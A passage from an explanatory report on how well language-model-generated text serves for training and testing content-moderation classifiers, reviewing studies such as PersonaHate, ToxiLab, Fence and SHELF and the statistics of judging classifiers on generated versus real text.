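But one of the four benchmarks, HateBenchSet, was written by language models, and DeBERTaV3 did best there, with 88.9. On the three human-written benchmarks it averaged 73.7, compared with 77.1 for Cardiff-RoBERTa. That gap comes entirely from one benchmark, which may overlap with Cardiff-RoBERTa's training data. Zhang and colleagues removed texts that annotators had called offensive but not hateful, which makes the tests easier, and they used one of the benchmarks to choose the four-vote rule.

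The difference between human- and machine-written text is clearer in another experiment. They further trained four detectors, already trained on hate speech or toxic comments, on the synthetic set. The averages below are F1 scores calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Human-written benchmarks, before | After | Machine-written benchmark, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 69.6 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 86.8 |
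| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 69.1 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 73.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 87.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that all four detectors improved significantly on average. Most of the improvement was on text written by language models, and the two stronger detectors did not improve on text written by people.

It is also unclear how much the personas contribute, because the researchers did not compare detectors trained with and without them. With the same generator and identity groups, persona prompts did produce more varied text than direct prompts, with an average distance between the texts' vectors of 0.58 rather than 0.42.

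With the training set fixed at 10,000 examples, using more generators or covering more identity groups raised average F1 on the human-written benchmarks. With five groups, replacing one generator with eight raised it from 67.3 to 72.3. With one generator, going from five groups to 34 raised it from 67.3 to 70.1. These figures come from the published tables. The paper's text gives different averages for some of the same runs, but also reports that both changes help. The study's headline gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups is misleading, because it appears to compare a set of 2,000 examples with one of 10,000.

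### Which remedies help most

*ToxiLab* (2024) tests fine-tuning the generator on real examples instead of putting them in the prompt. The next table compares this approach with the other remedies. The studies used different tasks and classifiers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Study | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples in the generator's prompt | Li and colleagues | +10.6 on average over ten tasks |
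| Generator fine-tuned on real examples | *ToxiLab* | +30 for sexual content, +6 for hate, +1 for violence, −2 for self-harm |
| Eight generators instead of one, 2,000 examples | Zhang and colleagues | +7.7 on human text |
| Eight generators instead of one, 10,000 examples | Zhang and colleagues | +5.0 on human text |
| Eight generators instead of one, full set | Zhang and colleagues | +1.0 on human text |
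| Synthetic training added to a detector trained on existing data | Zhang and colleagues | −0.8 to +2.0 on human text |

The best-supported method is to include real examples in the generator's prompt, which led to large gains on most of the subjective tasks. However, Li and colleagues drew these examples from a tenth of the real training data, which can be a lot of labelled text. A company with that much should also try training its classifier on it directly.

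The results in *ToxiLab* are less certain because the classifier was a very simple network. The generator's fine-tuning data covered sexual content, hate and violence but not self-harm, which may be why detection of self-harm did not improve.

Using several generators takes little work and needs no human labels, but the benefit shrinks as the training set grows. At full size, the training set from eight generators also had about 16,000 more examples than the set from one, so the one point of improvement that remains may come from the extra examples.

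The evidence on mixing in human text is thin, because none of these studies varied the human share while keeping the total amount of text fixed. The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest, but its detectors were trained on one kind of text and then the other, and may have forgotten some of what they learned from the first. Training on both together could work better. Nandwana and colleagues trained their guard this way. It did much worse on OpenAI's moderation test set when the synthetic exchanges were left out of its training data, but leaving them out also made the training set much smaller.

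Synthetic data seems most useful where the existing data has a gap. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 examples about six newer targets of hate, including people who wore masks or were vaccinated during the pandemic. On a benchmark covering those topics, training on these examples raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 from 61.1 to 72.7 and LFTW-RoBERTa's from 63.2 to 69.9. The same two detectors had gained nothing from 67,000 general examples on the older human-written benchmarks. A bank with thousands of texts labelled under its old policy should therefore probably generate mainly examples of the suggestions to groups that it now permits and of the individual recommendations that most resemble them.

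## What a test set written by a generator model can show

A generator could write both the bank's training set and its test set, and the bank would have thousands of test texts labelled under its new rule within hours. But a score on them would measure how the classifier handles text a language model wrote on request, and the bank needs to know how it will handle text from its customers and its own chatbot.

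### What generated tests are good for

Generated text helps most when real violations are rare. Self-harm content made up 0.04% of the OpenAI traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, so a developer labelling random prompts would have to read about 250,000 to find 100 violations. A generator can write 100 in minutes. If the classifier misses half of these, it is not ready for use. Catching nearly all of them is weaker evidence that it is ready, because real violations may be harder to recognise.

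A generator can also write pairs of texts that differ in one feature. "People within five years of retirement could consider a bond fund" and "You are within five years of retirement, so you could consider a bond fund" differ only in whom they address. Real recommendations to individuals usually differ from group suggestions in length, tone and subject too, so a classifier could separate them without relying on the addressee. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used the same principle to test how well models sort library texts. Language models wrote the texts to specifications that combined subject, genre, audience and style independently, which produced texts such as sermons about biotechnology, whereas in a real library a model could often predict a text's subject from its genre.

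In the first weeks after a rule change, the bank has no traffic under the new rule, so it can test only on generated text. A newly generated test also can't have been in an older model's training data.

Generated tests can also be deliberately hard. *ToxiGen* (2022), an early machine-written hate-speech dataset, includes statements generated to fool a classifier. In *NodeSyn* (2026), three guard models judged that chat models gave more violating responses to generated queries about self-harm than to human-written queries. Every classifier that Alderete and colleagues trained did worse on WildJailbreak, which was also written by language models, than on real prompts from ToxicChat. A low score on such a test shows that a classifier has a weakness, but not how often users will run into it.

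### One model behind the texts and the labels

If the same generator wrote the training and test texts from similar prompts, the test is in-distribution, even if its developers describe it otherwise. Training on even a small amount of text from the same source as the test can raise a classifier's score. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a decoder on human-labelled posts and tested it on GPT-HateCheck, a set of hate-speech tests written by a GPT model. The decoder scored lower than established moderation models until the researchers trained it on a tenth of that set. After that, it matched those models on the rest of the set.

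A related problem arises when a language model takes a test that it wrote itself. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) measure this with a "bias factor":

bias factor = (the model's lead over the average on its own test) − (its average lead on tests by other models)

A model that beats the average by 5 points on its own test and by 2 points on the others has a bias factor of 0.03. When six models wrote and took tests based on six datasets, the average bias factors were small, at most about 0.06.

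Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models favour their own text more than larger ones do, but their figures support this for only one of three model families. In the GPT family, the larger model has the higher bias factor. For the larger Llama model, the published average of −0.095 is the sum of its six values. The true average is −0.016, higher than the smaller Llama's −0.035. The conclusion holds for Mixtral, mostly because of one dataset of tweets.

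A generated test set can also contain wrong labels, because a generator asked for a violation may write something else. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions following the guidelines for two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. The researchers improved the prompts over several rounds, and one of them then judged 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions valid.

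A judge model can remove some of these mistakes, but not the ones it would make itself. Suppose the generator misapplies the exception for group suggestions and so mislabels 10% of the bank's test texts. Classifier A learned from the same generator and makes the same mistake, while classifier B applies the policy perfectly.

| | Score on the generated test | True accuracy on the same texts |
|---|---|---|
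| Classifier A | 100% | 90% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 100% |

The test ranks the worse classifier first, and a judge with the same misunderstanding would confirm every label.

A judge from another company may not be independent. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that gave full marks on several measures to every machine-written story, including stories by different models. People found little difference in quality between those stories and human-written ones. Marking stories differs from applying a rule, but the result is a reason to check a judge against people before relying on it.

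### Traces of generation

Classifiers learn features of generated text that readers may not notice. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these features to determine whether a classifier had been trained on generated text. They trained small encoders to classify film reviews, news articles and emails. Some encoders were trained only on human-written text. For the others, language models generated between 10% and 100% of the training text.

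The researchers then gave each encoder 200 generated texts and averaged the probability it assigned to the correct label. This average was higher for encoders trained on generated text. The researchers used 20 encoders with known training data to set a cut-off on the average. The cut-off identified the right kind of training data 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy on the 200 texts was less useful, because both kinds of encoder usually labelled them correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the generator wrote each text to fit a label, which leaves the classes further apart than in human text. If so, a generated test is easy for most classifiers, and those trained on generated text also label it with unusually high confidence. That confidence can mislead a developer choosing a threshold. If generated violations score about 0.98, a threshold of 0.9 would catch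 them but miss real violations that score 0.7.

Using a different generator for the test set removes only some of the traces. The method still worked in most cases when one model had written the encoder's training text and another had written the 200 test texts, so different models seem to leave similar traces. Each model also leaves some traces of its own, because on the film reviews a second method, which needs access to the encoder's weights, identified which of four language models had written the training text 94.5% of the time.

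Generators often repeat words from the label they were given, which is easy to detect. For example, a generator might keep using the word "advice" in violations of the advice policy. In SHELF, 19% of documents contain the name of their subject class in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of human-written books. When Bommarito deleted such label words, macro-F1 fell by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 points on the Gutenberg passages. Deleting the same number of random words had almost no effect. Label words therefore explain only a small part of why SHELF is easier. Telling the generator to avoid them reduced the repetition, but the texts then covered their assigned topics less well.

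Generated text doesn't always make a shortcut more reliable, though. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A known shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. Such pairs made up 1.5% of the generated data and 0.6% of the human data, but in both sets "yes" was correct for about nine in ten of them. Training on the generated pairs did not consistently increase a classifier's reliance on the shortcut.

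### Filtering, the mix of texts and repeated ideas

Developers often discard generated texts when judges disagree about the label. This removes wrong labels, but it also removes difficult texts, as it probably did in Jeon and colleagues' second test. Suppose a test has 1,000 texts, of which 800 are clear and 200 are borderline. A classifier gets 97% of the clear ones and 60% of the borderline ones right:

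(776 + 120) / 1,000 = 89.6%

If a filter drops 150 of the borderline texts and the classifier does equally well on the 50 that remain, the score becomes

(776 + 30) / 850 = 94.8%

The score has risen by 5 points with no change to the classifier.

The numbers in the example are realistic. Zhang and colleagues had three people label 400 of their PersonaHate texts. All three agreed on 281, and the judge models' labels matched theirs on 276 of these, or 98%. The judges matched the majority label on 87% of all 400 texts, which implies that they matched it on only about 60% of the other 119. A developer who filters a test set should report how many texts the filter removed and have people label a sample of them.

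The developer also decides what share of the test examples are violations, usually about half, so precision and F1 on the test do not carry over to live traffic. Recall depends on the mix of violation types. If the bank's classifier catches 95% of direct instructions to buy and 50% of recommendations disguised as personal experience, its recall across the two types could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how many of each the test contains.

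| Share of violations that are direct instructions | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 72.5% |
| 30% | 63.5% |

A generated test set can estimate recall for each kind of violation, but measuring how common each kind is requires real traffic. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) reports that the developers of Aila, an AI assistant that writes school lessons, tested its guardrails on lessons it had produced without user input. Users can steer a lesson away from the curriculum, so lessons made with users on the same topics could fall into different moderation categories. The developers recommend including real usage data in tests where possible.

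Finally, a large generated test may contain few ideas. Suppose a generator writes 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios. Like several answers to one question, these provide less information than 1,000 unrelated texts. A standard formula gives the number of independent texts that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of texts, m is the number of versions per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between a classifier's results on two versions of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 texts estimate accuracy about as precisely as 95 independent texts would. At 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is then about ±6 points, compared with ±2 for 1,000 independent texts.

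Random splits also rarely keep such versions together. In a SHELF pilot, eight models each wrote one document for each of 600 specifications, and a random split separated the documents for 598 of the specifications.

### Fence: generated training text, real test text

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guards on generated violations and tested them on real queries. According to the survey *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (2024), researchers commonly do something similar, training a small model on generated text and testing it on an existing benchmark.

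The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, built guards for two of the bank's applications. One guard detects prompt injections in a search engine for financial reports. The other detects off-topic questions to a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. The harmless training queries came from the applications' logs, and a language model generated all the violations.

With this design, a classifier could learn to distinguish generated text from real text instead of violations from permitted queries. It would then do well on a validation set with the same composition but fail on real violations. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a second language model, the discriminator, compare real and generated queries and explain which was which. They used its explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt until the generated queries looked more real.

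The discriminator was supposed to identify generated queries by style alone. When the researchers also allowed its prompt to change, it shifted towards using harmful content, which worked just as well, so they kept its prompt fixed.

The test sets contained only real queries labelled by people. The injection set had 114 violations among 581 queries, and the off-topic set had 46 among 200. The last row of the table is calculated from those counts.

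| Model | Off-topic accuracy | Off-topic macro-F1 | Injection accuracy | Injection macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, a decoder trained with LoRA | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Nomic, an encoder | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Labelling every query safe | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

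The injection result is good evidence that a small decoder can learn to recognise real violations by training on generated ones. The untrained decoder's scores exactly match those of a program that flags nothing, so the ability came from the training.

The off-topic guard is much weaker. Its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 violations and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 permitted queries. With so few violations, the 95% interval for its recall is roughly ±14 percentage points. Better generated training text seemed to help, since macro-F1 was 0.66 with the full method but only 0.45 with queries from a single pass of the generator.

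The comparison with GPT-5.2 is hard to interpret. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries, and on the injection test it flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompts so that careful prompt writing wouldn't favour either side. A model this capable probably missed nearly every off-topic query because the prompt described the topic badly, so a better prompt might reverse the result.

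*Fence* is also weak evidence for comparing encoders with decoders. The results mark only the trained decoder as using the new generation method, so it is unclear whether the encoder was trained on the same text. Because the test queries are real, all these scores are relevant to the two applications, but not to other products.

### Scores on generated and human tests

Several studies have run the same models on generated and human-written tests. The comparison by Machlovi and colleagues is the closest to policy classification. Established moderation models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the generated test set GPT-HateCheck, but OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74 on ten human-labelled datasets. Machlovi and colleagues suspect that developers have fitted such models too closely to synthetic text.

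A change in the rule for what counts as unsafe could explain much of that gap. The researchers converted ten sets of labels into "safe" and "unsafe", and treated everything one dataset called offensive as unsafe, including a harmless-looking post about eating yellow snow. HateCheck, a human-written test set, is a better comparison because it resembles GPT-HateCheck in purpose and design. On HateCheck, OpenAI's model scored 0.80 and Llama Guard 0.84, so a gap of about 10 points remains.

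Gill and colleagues kept the same task and guidelines. They removed invalid or ambiguous questions and gave both versions of each reading test to five language models. The DROP column gives F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. For CondaQA, a model had to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
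|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |

The five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals, and ranked in the same order on both. On CondaQA, Llama fell from first on the original questions to last on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests are not reliable even for comparing models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from CondaQA, where the percentages are based on only 43 or 44 sets of passages. The three models from OpenAI, which also made the generator, all moved up on CondaQA, as they would if models did better on tests generated by a model from the same company, but their ranks did not change on DROP.

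Maheshwari and colleagues compared six language models on 200 real examples per dataset and on generated versions. They calculated the average squared difference between a model's scores on the real and generated data. The third column gives the square root of that average, which is roughly the typical gap between the two scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that the real and generated data ranked the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

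| Task | Average squared difference | Typical gap (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a voice assistant, 7 intents | 0.00 | Under 7 | 0.94 |
| Questions about flights, 17 intents | 0.06 | 24 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of two headlines | 0.04 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Names in political text, exact matches | 0.02 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Names in political text, partial matches | 0.02 | 14 | 0.20 |

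The generated tests ranked the models well on sorting requests by intent, the task most like policy classification. The rank correlation of 0.94 means that only one neighbouring pair among the six models swapped places. With so few models, values below about 0.89 could easily arise by chance. The intents in these datasets are also much more clear-cut than most policies.

Bommarito's comparison has 24 encoders, so it is more informative about rankings. The encoders' ranking on SHELF had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on Gutenberg passages and 0.77 with their ranking on library catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-written sources were more closely correlated with each other, at 0.96, although the confidence intervals overlap. The scores themselves did not carry over. A simple word-counting classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents and 0.32 on the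 Gutenberg passages. Scores also dropped between the two human-written sources, as a classifier trained on Gutenberg passages scored 0.51 on other Gutenberg passages and 0.21 on the catalogue records.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in search engines. Systems scored higher on generated queries than on real ones, and higher with GPT-4's labels than with people's. The systems' ranking changed less than their scores. On one of two measures, GPT-4's labels also gave a small extra advantage to systems built on GPT models. An earlier study, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), had found little or no such bias.

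Absolute scores from generated tests are therefore a poor guide, and the gap varies too much between tasks for a developer to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Rankings are reliable more often, mainly when the models differ clearly in ability. The bank's choice may be harder than any of these comparisons. If it compares a classifier trained on a generator's text with a judge model that had no such training, a test written by the same generator favours the classifier. None of these studies measures how much that advantage distorts a ranking.

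### Making the evidence stronger

The easiest improvement is to use a different generator for the test, with prompts and scenarios written by someone else. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging over tests from several large models, because no single generator was best on every task. This reduces the advantage of a classifier that has learned one generator's patterns, but it does not reduce the effect of traces that all the generators share.

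People should also check the labels. Human annotators validated the test set of *ToxiGen*. Annotators should see the policy but not the intended label, and they should check a sample drawn before any filtering. If they find 10 wrong labels among 200 texts, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 percentage points.

A human audit is less useful for judging whether the texts are realistic or hard enough. People thought 59% of a sample of PersonaHate texts were human-written, but classifiers can detect traces of machine generation that people miss. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language researchers to compare generated and human-written test items. They often preferred the generated items, which followed the guidelines more closely, but those items were generally easier for the models.

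Measuring how well the classifier will do on real text requires testing it on real text, but even a small sample is useful. If the classifier labels 78% of 200 random live texts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on live text is about 72% to 84%. That is narrow enough to reject a generated test's score of 95% as an estimate of that accuracy, but too wide to distinguish the classifier from one that is 75% accurate.

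Recall is much harder to estimate this way. Suppose the classifier flags 300 of 10,000 live texts. People label 100 of the flagged texts and find 60 violations, so the estimate for all 300 is about 180. They also label 200 of the 9,700 texts that passed and find one violation, which gives an estimate of about 49 missed violations and a recall of 79%. But one violation in 200 is consistent with anything from 1 to about 270 missed violations, so the true recall could be between 40% and 99%. Labelling a larger share of the passed texts that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results to allow for this, usually narrows the range. Generated violations can add to such a sample by showing which kinds the classifier misses.

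### Correcting a judge's labels

A judge model can label far more live texts than people can, but its standards may be consistently stricter or more lenient than theirs. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary analysis, a judge model and human markers agreed on which of two language models was better in 132 of 136 pairs, but the judge's marks averaged 33.4% and the human markers' averaged 39.7%.

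Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects this kind of error. It uses a large sample of N texts that only the judge has labelled and a small sample of n texts that both the judge and people have labelled. Write g = 1 if the classifier's verdict matches the judge's label and g = 0 if not, and define h in the same way for the human label. The estimate of the classifier's accuracy is

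(1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ)

where the first sum covers the large sample and the second covers the small one. The first term is the accuracy according to the judge, and the second corrects for the judge's average error.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 live texts and agrees with the classifier on 85% of them. On 200 other live texts, the classifier matches the judge's label 168 times (84%) and the human label 156 times (78%). Subtracting this 6-point difference from 85% gives an estimate of 79% for the classifier's agreement with human labels on live text.

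The standard error is approximately

√(Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n)

If the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 200 texts, the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points, compared with ±5.7 from the human labels alone. With a worse judge that disagreed with them on 60 texts, and the same correction of −6 points, the interval would be ±7.6 points, and the bank would do better to use the human labels alone. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight.

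Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's labeling errors but not for unrepresentative texts. Both samples must be random draws from the traffic the bank cares about. If both consist of generated texts, the method gives a good estimate of accuracy on generated texts. If the 10,000 are generated and the 200 are real, the correction doesn't apply, because the judge may make different mistakes on the two kinds of text.
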